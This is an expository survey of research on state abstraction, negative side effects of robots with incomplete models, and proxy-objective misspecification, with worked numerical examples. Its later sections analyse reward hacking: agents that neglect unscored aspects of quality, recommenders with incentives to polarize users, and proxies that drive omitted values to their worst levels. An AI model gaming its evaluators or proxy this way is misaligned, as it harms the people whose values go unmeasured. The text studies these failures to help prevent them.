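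The more lenient measure in Abel's dissertation is the value lost by the best policy that the blocks can express. With the new penalty, this loss is zero for the bit z when a and b otherwise tie, because "always choose a" is a policy over blocks, but it is H/2 for the varnish.

In reinforcement learning, merging states that require different treatment is called state aliasing. *Bad Habits* (2023) cites an older observation that state abstraction and state aliasing are two sides of the same coin. In the varnish example, leaving the varnish out of the model is a perfect abstraction for a reward that counts only deliveries, but it becomes aliasing once the floor counts too.

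### Is the objective at fault, or the abstraction?

A reader could object that neither example is really about abstraction, because the designer wrote the wrong reward and the smaller model merely kept it. Like Move and Glide, a and b also tie in the full model, and b is also optimal there once its reward is slightly higher.

This correctly explains where the harm comes from. With the reward unchanged, abstraction may even reduce the harm. A planner whose model includes the varnish, but whose reward does not penalize driving through it, could break ties in a way that takes it through the wet corridor every day, causing an average harm of H. The planner whose model omits the varnish causes an average harm of only H/2.

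But the objection concerns the cause of the problem, and a designer also needs to be able to notice and correct it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) distinguishes between observing a side effect and recognizing that it is undesirable. An agent might observe a scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. Whether it can observe the scratch generally depends on its sensors and on how it represents the state. An agent with a faulty reward doesn't know that scratches are bad, and if its abstraction drops the scratch, it can't use that knowledge when someone supplies it.

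Better abstraction methods will not solve this on their own, because dropping z is correct by their standard. In *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025), the optimal abstraction keeps only the distinctions it cannot discard without exceeding a given limit on value loss, so it drops z. Methods that refine a model over time are no more likely to recover z. Rosas proposes that an agent start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the error from unfinished learning falls below the error from the abstraction. For z, the abstraction error is already zero, so the agent would never split those blocks under this rule.

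It is sensible to plan with the small model and then audit the resulting policy in the large ground model. Simulating a single policy in the ground model usually takes far less computation than finding the best policy there, so the audit need not cancel out the computation saved by planning with the small model. The audit would reveal the damage in both examples, though in the varnish case the designer would then have to build a new abstraction. It does not help with unrepresented features, since the ground model lacks them too.

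### Covering several rewards at once

The theorem extends to other things people may come to care about if a designer can list them in advance. Suppose there are several reward functions r₁, r₂, …, each between 0 and 1, with one for deliveries, one for the floor, and so on. The designer merges two states only if, for every action, they agree within ε on every reward and on the chance of reaching each block.

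Now take any weighted average of the rewards,

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1.

Two merged states differ in r by at most w₁ε + w₂ε + … = ε. The transitions do not depend on the rewards, so the same blocks meet the requirement for r, and the corrected bound applies with the same ε. When priorities change, the designer can change the weights and solve the small model again without rebuilding it. This works because the block average of a mix of rewards is the same mix of their block averages.

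Solving it again is essential, since the old policy may be poor under the new weights. Some methods for transferring what an agent has learned try to avoid this step. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes each reward as a weighted sum of fixed features and stores how much of each feature the agent can expect to accumulate under a given policy. Applying new weights to these quantities immediately gives that policy's value under the new reward. But *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) points out that reusing them across tasks requires the new optimal policy to resemble the old ones. The 2016 paper also correctly observes that a weighted sum can express any reward, since the reward itself could be one of the features, but this requires someone to include it.

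Merged states must also agree on transitions, because states with similar optimal action values under each reward separately can differ under a mixture of the rewards. Suppose that every action from state s leads to a place where the agent can collect either one unit of r₁ or one unit of r₂, and every action from state s′ leads to a place where it collects both. The two states are equally good under r₁ alone, because the agent in s can choose r₁, and they are equally good under r₂ alone for the same reason. With half the weight on each reward, the actions in s′ are worth twice as much as those in s. Comparing transitions would keep s and s′ separate, because they lead to blocks with different rewards.

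A designer who prefers to compare optimal action values therefore has to assume similarity for every reward or environment that might arise. Zhou and Mannor (2025) explicitly make such an assumption in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*. They want to choose a small set of actions that works well across a whole family of decision problems, as when a pharmacy decides which drugs to stock for patients who respond differently. They use the first step of the 2016 proof to handle large state spaces, but they need similarity to hold over the entire family. They assume that the closer two state-action pairs are in a fixed description, the less likely their optimal values are to differ much in a randomly drawn problem. Two pairs with identical descriptions must then have equal optimal values with probability 1, so the assumption rules out any effect from a feature missing from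 the description. If such a feature does make a difference in some patients, the assumption is false and the guarantee does not apply.

Large penalties need finer blocks. Suppose the designer wants to maximize r − λh, where h is a harm between 0 and 1 and λ is its weight. Apart from a constant, this is 1 + λ times a weighted average of r and 1 − h, so the bound is 1 + λ times as large. With 8 blocks, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001, the bound for an ordinary average is about 0.15. With λ = 99 it is about 15, which is more than all the delivery reward the robot could earn. A designer who gives the floor that much weight would need to cut ε by a factor of 100 to bring the bound back to 0.15.

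Including a harm among the rewards has another benefit, which does not depend on optimizing for it. The 2016 theorem concerns only the best policy in the small model, but later versions cover every policy over blocks. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the value the small model predicts for any such policy differs from its true value by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ Rmax ε_P/(1 − γ)²,

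where ε_R is the largest error in the reward and ε_P the largest error in the probabilities of the next block. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves a similar result for tasks of fixed length, in which the error grows with the square of the number of steps.

If the designer replaces the reward with h, this becomes a limit on the small model's error in predicting harm. With both errors at 0.001, γ = 0.9 and h at most 1, the predicted total is off by no more than 0.1. A designer could set a ceiling on harm and reject any policy whose predicted harm comes within 0.1 of it, even if the planner chose that policy only to speed up deliveries. The small model cannot make such a prediction for the bit z, because h takes both the values 0 and H within the same block.

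Whether a harm is covered depends on how much it varies inside the blocks. A harm that depends only on x is safe to add later, even if nobody considered it when building the model. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) makes the corresponding point about bisimulation, which keeps only the variables that directly or indirectly influence the reward. Such an abstraction carries over to a new task only if the new reward depends on no other variables. The paper's own method keeps every variable that the agent can control, whether or not it affects the current reward. It would keep z, since action b changes it, but the model would be larger.

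A stronger requirement is that a representation suit every possible reward on states. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains an agent to reach many different goals, and proves that if the goals include every state, the resulting representation is sufficient for any task whose reward depends only on the state. Merging states, however, cannot meet this requirement and still produce a smaller model. For each state, there is a possible reward that pays 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. Preserving all of these rewards to within less than 1 requires a separate block for each state, which is the ground model again. Even the ground model covers only rewards that depend on the states someone described, and none of those states includes the person asleep above the courier's ramp.

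## Robots that do the task optimally and cause damage on the way

One practical response to the examples so far is to let the robot start work with a model that covers its task, and teach it a penalty when people complain about the damage. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) developed this into a planning method in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*. They followed it with a full-length paper, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), and an extended journal article, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

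In their standard example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything that affects how long the job takes but omits the dirt that the box leaves on the rug, which the designer overlooked. The robot therefore pushes the box over the rug whenever that is the quickest way.

### Zero value loss by assumption

Abel and colleagues had to prove that a policy from a small model does reasonably well in a large one. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume something stronger, that a policy that is optimal for the task in M̃, the model the robot plans with, is also optimal for the task in M*, the environment it acts in. This assumption makes the value loss on the task zero. But M* also has a second objective, avoiding side effects, which the robot doesn't know about, so it can still do damage such as dirtying a rug.

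The assumption fits the way engineers test robots. According to the journal article, designers normally check that a model contains the details relevant to the task. An omission that makes the robot late is likely to show up in testing, but one that only dirties a rug may go unnoticed until the robot is in someone's home. The article attributes such omissions partly to unforeseen features of the place where the robot is used and to cultural differences between developers and users. In 2015 The Guardian reported that a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea had sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. A model can predict very well how quickly a floor gets clean without including a variable for whether someone is sleeping on it. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, a public repository, collects incidents from real deployments, partly so that researchers can test their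 methods on more than simple grid worlds.

The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* classifies side effects by seven properties. The method for learning from feedback covers only some of these kinds of side effects.

| Property | Possible values | What the method covers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | undesirable but not safety-critical |
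| Reversibility | reversible or irreversible | irreversible by the robot, in the experiments |
| Avoidability | avoidable or unavoidable during the task | both |
| Frequency | common or rare | no stated restriction |
| Stochasticity | deterministic or probabilistic | deterministic |
| Observability | full, partial or none | the robot may observe only the penalty |
| Exclusivity | stops the robot from finishing the task, or not | does not stop it |

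The harm must also follow immediately from a single action. If one trip across a lawn leaves no mark but a hundred trips wear a path, no penalty on individual moves describes the damage correctly. (An earlier paper, *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019), uses "negative side effects" for something else: a robot having to stop and replan in a risky place, such as a street, because its model left out some possible outcomes.)

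### Turning complaints into a penalty

Once the robot is at work, it gathers feedback on what it does. The journal article compares five ways of doing this.

| Feedback | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The robot picks a state and an action at random, and a person states the exact penalty. | People can seldom put an exact number on a harm. |
| Approval | A person accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions. | A rejection does not show how bad the action is. |
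| Corrections | A person watches the robot and substitutes a better action when necessary. | Someone has to watch all the time, and the robot treats every other action in that state as unacceptable. |
| Demonstrations | A person performs the task, and the robot treats its own choices as harmful wherever they differ. | The robot learns nothing about states the person never enters. |
| Exploration | The robot sometimes tries a random action and receives the penalty. | The robot may have to cause a harm to learn about it. |

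The robot uses this feedback to train a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict the penalty for actions that nobody has judged. It then adds the predictions to its model as a second reward function and plans again. The original reward function does not change, so a mistake about rugs cannot affect the original reward for pushing boxes.

A robot may do some of the damage before it has learned to avoid it. Where exploration is too risky, as in driving, the researchers suggest that the robot explore in a simulator. But then somebody has to program the penalty into the simulator, and they can only do that for harms they have already thought of.

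### Task first, with some slack

The two rewards may have different units, such as the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore rank the objectives, with the task first, instead of adding them up. The robot reduces the penalty as far as it can without giving up more task value than a set amount δ, called the slack. This ranking suits owners who would rather put up with some dirt than wait ten times as long for the box. With some other methods, which rely on people to say which features may change, the robot stops working if it cannot avoid a side effect.

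Users can choose the slack themselves, but the researchers also give an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that allows the robot to avoid side effects altogether:

1. Compute the best task value from the starting state, using all actions.
2. Disable each action in the states where it causes a side effect.
3. Compute the best task value again. If the robot can no longer complete the task, return an infinite slack.
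4. Otherwise, return the difference between the two values.

A policy without side effects can use only the actions that remain after step 2, so it cannot do better than the value computed in step 3. A smaller slack would therefore not be enough.

In the researchers' driving problem, a fast move costs 1 and a slow move costs 2. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. Suppose a car has to drive through ten squares in a row, with no way around. Two have puddles, and a pedestrian is standing beside the second.

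Without discounting, the car's original policy of driving fast throughout has a task cost of 10 and a penalty of 15. Disabling fast moves through puddles raises the task cost to 12, so the algorithm returns a slack of 2. With that slack, the car slows down for both puddles and splashes nobody. With a slack of 1, it can slow down only once, and it does so beside the pedestrian, which leaves a penalty of 5.

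This assumes that the car has learned the exact penalties. In the experiments, a person giving strict approval rejects every action with a side effect, and the robot gives all of these actions the same penalty. A car with a slack of 1 may then slow down for the puddle with no pedestrian nearby and drench the pedestrian at the other. If the person is lenient and rejects only severe splashes, the car never learns to slow down for the puddle with no pedestrian nearby, however much slack it has.

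The rule for enforcing the slack is also a problem, because it is much stricter than a limit on the total loss. The journal article defines an action as available in a state only if its task value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best action's. Losing that much at every step adds up to δ, by the same sum as in the 2016 proof, so the rule keeps the total loss within the slack. But the experiments use γ = 0.95, so a slack of 2 allows a loss of only 0.1 at any one step, while slowing down for a puddle reduces task value by 1. Applied literally, the rule would forbid the car to slow down at all unless the designer allowed a slack of 20. The experiments greatly reduced side effects with the slack the algorithm returned, so the planner presumably applied the rule more loosely.

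### How well learning from feedback works

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on driving and on pushing a box, using five 15 × 15 grids for each problem. In the box problem, each action took one unit of time, and pushing the box incurred a penalty of 10 on one type of surface, 5 on another, and none elsewhere. The robot learned to predict the penalty from the surface type and whether it was pushing the box. In the driving problem, it learned from its speed and the presence of puddles and pedestrians.

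When the robot could avoid side effects, learning from corrections took the least feedback. Random queries and strict approval also reduced the penalty substantially after 500 samples. Demonstrations were less reliable. They did better than no feedback, but adding more did not always help. Exploration worked after a reasonable number of trial runs.

The researchers also tried a method that subtracts a weighted penalty from the task reward. It did poorly when the penalty was learned from random queries, but with a perfect model of the side effects it sometimes did nearly as well as a robot that knew the harms from the start.

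Avoiding side effects typically required slack within 15 percent of the task's expected cost. The researchers therefore set the slack at 15 percent for cases where the robot could not avoid them. Strict approval did worse in these cases, because a robot that has to cause some harm needs to know which harm is milder. The planner will also use all of its slack for a small reduction in side effects. In one of the article's examples, a robot may give up half of its task value to avoid all side effects, although giving up a quarter would leave a penalty of only 3.

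### When the robot does not represent the rug

In both problems, the robot's model included the features that determine the harm, so these are what earlier sections called unrewarded features. The 2020 paper explicitly assumes that side effects correlate with the features in M̃. This assumption may not hold, because a designer who left a harm out of the reward as irrelevant to the task may well leave its causes out of the state for the same reason, and an abstraction algorithm would delete them.

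In the journal article, the researchers tested this case by removing the surface type from the box problem, and the puddles and pedestrians from the driving problem. The robot could then learn only from whether it was pushing the box in the first, and from its speed in the second. It received contradictory feedback, because the same action in what looked like the same situation was sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless, and it became worse at avoiding side effects.

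The car in the ten-square example shows why. If it learns only from its speed, its best estimate is the average penalty for a fast move, 15/10 = 1.5. With a slack of 2, it will slow down on two squares, but it has no reason to choose squares with puddles. Choosing at random reduces the expected penalty by 2 × 1.5 = 3, from 15 to 12. To avoid splashing anyone, the car would have to drive slowly all the way, at a cost of 20 instead of 12. The varnish example in the previous section had the same problem, since every policy without information about the varnish caused an average harm of H/2.

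The car could use its location in place of the missing features as long as the puddles never moved. But it would then need feedback about every square, and would have to start again on the next street.

### Changing the room instead

A person can sometimes solve this problem without teaching the robot anything. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) proposes that someone change the surroundings, for instance by putting a protective sheet over the rug. Companies already adapt buildings to improve robots' performance. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare.

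In the journal version, the robot plans as usual and shows a person some sample routes. The person estimates the harm and chooses the change to the surroundings that reduces it most, after subtracting the cost of the change. The robot then plans again in the changed surroundings. The person keeps the change only if the harm has gone down and the robot can still complete its task within the allowed slack.

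Deleting features is an advantage here. If a change affects only features that the robot's policy does not depend on, the policy stays the same, so the robot needs no slack or retraining. For example, a robot without a variable for the rug will take the same route after someone removes the rug.

The researchers tested this on a box-pushing problem in which pushing the box over a rug or knocking over a vase carried a penalty of 5. There were 24 possible changes. Removing the rug cost 0.4 per unit of area, and moving the vase cost 1. With no slack, the person could find a change that prevented every side effect after seeing at most five sample routes. Learning from feedback failed in the same problem, partly because the robot's state included only its location and whether it was pushing the box.

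In one driving problem, going fast over a shallow pothole carried a penalty of 2, and over a deep one a penalty of 5. The possible changes included filling potholes, at 2 units each, and lowering speed limits. With a slack of 25 percent, a person who considered all the changes could prevent every side effect after seeing ten routes. Considering only four changes reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

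The procedure never leaves the estimated harm higher than it started, but it isn't guaranteed to bring that harm below the level the person is willing to accept. It also requires someone who can predict the robot's behavior from a few routes and who knows what that behavior damages, including things the robot's model can leave out, such as the rug. A permanent change may also cause trouble for other robots or later tasks.

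### Why a task-first ranking is wrong for serious harm

If the slack is zero, the car in the example drives fast past the pedestrian. Raising the penalty for splashing from 10 to 10,000 does not change this, because the penalty only affects the choice among policies that do not lose too much task value. The result would be the same if the car were about to hit the pedestrian instead of splashing them. A bound on the task loss therefore also limits how much task value the robot may give up to protect people.

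The survey calls the method unsuitable for safety-critical consequences. In the journal article, Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that users would expect the robot to put avoiding such harms ahead of the task. They also argue that a safety-critical side effect can justify taking a robot out of service to redesign its reward, a step their method is meant to avoid.

Later work by the group, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), relaxes the ranking by using a weighted sum of the task reward and the learned penalty. The robot groups similar states and asks for more feedback in groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It chooses among feedback formats, such as corrections and approval, based on how much it expects to learn, how much effort the format demands of the person and how likely the person is to answer.

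With a weighted sum, the size of the penalty matters again. But the experiments weight both objectives at 1 and penalize each severe side effect by 10, so the robot would still cause one if that saved more than ten moves. The sum also sets no limit on the task loss. The average costs of completing the task in the four test problems were:

| Problem | No feedback | Adaptive feedback | Full knowledge of the harms |
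|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a city without damaging grass | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Reaching a goal without breaking vases | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Pushing a box through hazard zones | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Crossing a road in the Atari game Freeway | 61,661 | 1,726.5 | 3,759.8 |

In the city and vase problems, where the robot could not avoid all side effects, adaptive feedback raised the task cost by 36 percent and 75 percent, respectively. Anand and Saisubramanian describe the effect on task performance as not substantial, but a 75 percent increase would be hard to overlook in a delivery service. In the box problem, where the robot could wrap the box for a cost of 1 before pushing it, the task cost rose by 16 percent.

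In Freeway, the player is a chicken, and the paper counts being hit by a car as a severe side effect. But a hit also delays the chicken by sending it back to its previous position. Without feedback, the chicken takes about 36 times as long to cross as with it. The paper still assumes that the robot's model contains everything necessary for the task, even though being hit is one of the main obstacles to crossing. The model's policy was evidently far from optimal for crossing the road, so zero value loss was a poor assumption.

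The ranking of objectives can also vary with the situation. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) describes a car that puts travel time first on a highway and pedestrian safety first in a busy city. The paper's planner finds a separate policy for each context and combines them. The combined policy can trap the car in a loop if one context's policy sends it into an area where another's sends it back. The planner therefore checks whether the car can reach its destination from every state. If not, it revises the policies for less important contexts first, while holding the actions in more important ones fixed.

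A car that puts safety first in the city would slow down for both puddles without any slack. The destination check also prevents a planner from keeping the car parked to protect everyone. But the check requires only a nonzero chance of arriving, so it does not limit the delay.

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the original approach to harms that arise from interactions between robots in a team. For example, two delivery carts might each leave enough room in a corridor but block it when parked side by side. The robots learn together to avoid such harms, and in two test problems they did so better than robots that learned separately. They still put their assigned tasks first, but may fall short of optimal performance on them by up to a set amount, called the slack.

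With all of these extensions, the model must still represent what causes the harm. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot groups states by features such as the presence of a vase or a carpet, so it cannot ask useful questions about a distinction its features do not capture. In Rustagi and colleagues' planner, the state's features determine the context. When the contexts are unlabeled, the planner infers them from expert drivers' routes, but it can tell a school street from an ordinary one only if some feature differs between them.

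## When optimization pushes omitted attributes to their worst values

In most of the examples so far, the robot gained nothing from the harm it did. An objective *permits* a harm if some optimal policies cause it and others avoid it, and *induces* the harm if every optimal policy causes it. The coffee robot's objective permitted the scuffing when Move and Glide tied, and induced it when Move was slightly more reliable, but only because the two actions' reliabilities happened to differ. Other objectives induce harm more systematically, because the agent can get more of what the objective counts by giving up something else people value.

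*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) offers a formal test for one kind of induced harm. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. In the paper's example, an algorithm recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the algorithm may have an incentive to polarize the user. The coffee robot has no such incentive to scuff the floor, since a scuff does not make the coffee arrive any sooner.

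*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that researchers who treat accidental side effects separately from such incentives assume that the accidental ones are generally more innocuous. The scuffed floor example does not support this assumption, because the loss c can be arbitrarily large. But better optimization affects the two differently. A more capable coffee robot need not scuff the floor more than a clumsy one, whereas an agent that gains by lowering something will tend to lower it further as it becomes more capable.

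### A world with a limited budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when every objective that omits an attribute people value will eventually do damage. Their model describes the world by L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute that people value. True utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and the cost C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower limit b_i. A state is feasible if it satisfies the constraint and all the lower limits.

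The designer gives the robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model does not specify how the robot does this or whether it represents the omitted attributes internally. The robot is perfect by the standard of the earlier theorems, because it ultimately loses none of the value that its stated objective measures.

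Unlike the scuffed floor, an omitted attribute in this model uses up resources, so its level affects how high the proxy can go. An exact abstraction would therefore have to keep it, just as Dean and Givan's algorithm kept feature B. Keeping the attribute does not protect it, because the planner uses the information to work out what it can take away.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their limits

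Theorem 1 concerns a robot whose path settles at some state s*. Every omitted attribute is then at its lower limit in s*. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose an omitted attribute k is above its limit in s*. Lower it by an amount ε small enough to keep it above the limit.
2. The cost rises with every attribute, so this change reduces it, and C is now strictly below 0.
3. The cost is continuous, so the robot can raise some attribute j in the proxy by a small amount δ and still satisfy the constraint.
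4. The proxy rises with j and does not depend on k, so it is higher in the new state than in s*. But s* was supposed to have the highest proxy value of all feasible states.

The proof does not use true utility, so, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the theorem also covers a proxy that has merely correlated in the past with what people value. Suppose people care only about x, and a designer measures y because the two have usually risen and fallen together. Wherever x and y compete for resources, an agent that maximizes y will still push x to its lower limit.

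Agents that respond only partly to the proxy show a milder version of the same effect. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an AI agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, of which its evaluators score only some. The agent gives a weight of λ to the scores and 1 − λ to what its designer wants. Wang and Huang prove that the unscored aspects never get more effort than they would under the designer's objective, and usually get less. Suppose two aspects matter equally but only one is scored, and quality in each grows with the square root of effort. If λ = ½ and the score gives its aspect the same weight as the designer does, the unscored aspect gets 20 percent of the effort instead of 50. As λ approaches 1, its share falls to zero.

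### How much utility the robot can destroy

Theorem 1 leaves open whether the outcome is bad, since people may not mind much if an omitted attribute falls to its limit. Suppose an office pays for its courier robots and its building maintenance from one budget. Let x be the quality of deliveries and y the condition of the building, both measured relative to today's level, so both start at 0. Utility and the constraint are

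U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y), with x + y ≤ 0.

Utility today is −2, the highest feasible value, because an extra unit of budget is currently worth the same whether it goes to deliveries or maintenance. The designer's proxy is x alone, so the robot moves money from maintenance to deliveries until y reaches its lower limit b and x = −b.

| Lower limit b | Final x | Utility from deliveries | Utility from the building | Total |
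|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.37 | −2.72 | −3.09 |
| −2 | 2 | −0.14 | −7.39 | −7.52 |
| −5 | 5 | −0.01 | −148.41 | −148.42 |

Better deliveries can never add as much as 1 to today's utility, but the damage to the building grows exponentially and without limit as b falls.

Theorem 2 identifies the problems in which this happens for every proxy that omits something. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least u, ignoring the lower limits on attributes, is compact. In this model, that means states far enough away in any direction either violate the cost constraint or have utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, a low enough lower limit on that attribute guarantees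 that utility ends up at or below u.

The main half of the proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that, among the states with a utility of at least u, some state has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, provided the attribute's lower limit is low enough to allow it. The highest proxy values therefore occur only in states with a utility below u, and a robot that keeps improving the proxy ends up in such a state.

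Diminishing returns are usually enough to make the condition hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, or

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i).

The sets are compact if U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, each attribute's cost rises at or above some minimum rate, and each sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as its attribute increases. In the office example, the sensitivities are e^(−x) and e^(−y), so these conditions hold.

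### Recommending content

The paper's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100 because users' attention and screen space are limited. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The service starts with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. As it optimizes the proxy, utility rises, then levels off and falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern for every possible pair of proxy attributes.

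Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total utility of 16. Utility peaks at 20, when all four are at 5. If no attribute can fall below 0, the service ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1. Users and designers are worse off than at the start, though not catastrophically. The arbitrarily large losses of Theorem 2 cannot occur here. The model requires the sum of squares to rise with each attribute, which happens only while the attributes are at least 0, so the example fits the model only if their lower limits are 0 or more.

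### Holding things fixed, or changing the proxy

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to have the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The designer defines the proxy as true utility with the unmentioned attributes held at their starting levels. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so raising the proxy always raises true utility. If the office starts with money to spare, at x = −1 and y = −1, the robot can raise x to 1 without touching the building, and utility rises from −5.44 to −3.09. It cannot reach the optimum of −2, because that would also require improving the building. The harder problem is getting a robot to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. Some planners attempt this by minimizing the number of features they change.

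The other remedy is for a person to update the proxy at regular intervals. This does not work with every robot, because in the worst case a robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a proxy attribute, and the best a person can do is switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only as far as necessary to raise the proxy. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small increase that such a robot makes in the proxy also increases true utility. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to update the proxy before the changes go too far.

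Suppose the office has overspent on maintenance and starts at x = −2 and y = 2, with a utility of −7.52. The sensitivity of x is 7.39 and that of y is 0.14, so x is the right proxy. Utility rises to −2 as the robot reaches x = 0. The two sensitivities are equal at that point, and the person should stop the robot there. If the person waits until x = 1, utility falls to −3.09, and by x = 2 it is back to −7.52.

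Combining the two remedies guarantees that the world converges to the best feasible state. At each step the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the other attributes stay fixed. Neth objects that this requires someone to measure every attribute and its sensitivity in every state, although designers use proxies because they cannot measure everything. Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping whenever things start to get worse. This requires only a rough sense of whether utility is rising or falling, but that can be hard to judge if the effects are delayed or if something other than the robot is making things worse.

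### What the compactness condition gets wrong

Neth also has two objections to Theorem 2. First, the theorem describes what would happen if the lower limits were low enough, without showing that they are. In Neth's example, people value happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, which satisfies compactness. A robot that maximizes happiness brings x to about 4.25 and y to 0. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both attributes started at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both started at 2, because the lower limit on beauty keeps its loss to 2, less than the gain in happiness of about 2.25.

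The second objection is that requiring compactness excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If utility never falls below some u, then every feasible state has utility of at least u, however low one of its attributes is, so the set of feasible states with at least that utility is unbounded. The requirement therefore rules out many reasonable views about value. Neth replaces x + y in the example with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which stays between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states the same way, and the robot ends up in the same state, but compactness now fails. Unbounded utilities also cause problems in the theory of choice under uncertainty.

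In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions that take the actual lower limits into account:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower limit.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its lower limit in the starting state, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its limit is worse than the starting state.

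By Theorem 1, a robot that maximizes the proxy pushes all omitted attributes to their worst values. The resulting state cannot be the best feasible one if Minimal Balance holds, and it is worse than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds. Neth's happiness example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, since both attributes are about 3.32 in the best state, but it satisfies Actual Balance only from the higher starting point.

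Both conditions restrict the utility function less than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so a utility function can satisfy either one and still have a lowest level. However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because Theorem 1 establishes where the robot will end up and Actual Balance is the assumption that this state is worse than the starting one. The condition is still useful because it gives people a specific comparison to make. For example, the office manager can ask whether any improvement in deliveries would make up for the building being in the worst condition it could reach.

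Neth stresses that these are results about the long run. They say nothing about how quickly utility falls, or whether it rises first.

### Proxies that are nearly right

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that neither a more accurate proxy nor one that mentions every attribute is enough to rule out disaster. They call a proxy catastrophic if any agent that optimizes it, given enough power, brings true value down to the lowest level of any state.

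The simplest model has finitely many states, and people rate each one from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the designers' test if it wrongly rates at most a certain share of the states. One example is a railway junction where an AI agent controls two switches.

| State | Human rating | Proxy rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
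| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states, but an agent that maximizes it will make the trains crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, and do not rate all states the same, an error on a single state can always produce a catastrophic proxy. The designers' test would therefore have to allow no errors, and with twenty switches there are about a million states to check.

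If people gave a perfect rating of 1.0 to both trains going straight, and the proxy did too, the crash would only tie with that state, so the proxy would permit the crash without inducing it. As long as people use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic proxy must misrate every state that people rate as perfect and at least one other state.

The railway proxy passes a test of how many ratings are wrong but would fail a test of how large the errors are. If no rating were off by more than ε, the state with the highest proxy rating would be at most 2ε worse than the best state, for the same reason as in the second step of the 2016 proof. The rating for the crash is off by 1. Designers who can check only a sample of the states cannot rule out such an error. In a version with continuously many states, Cross and colleagues let the proxy differ from the human rating by more than a set tolerance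 on a small fraction of the sampled states. A catastrophic proxy exists however small the tolerance and the fraction are, because the proxy's rating can be close to the human rating almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state.

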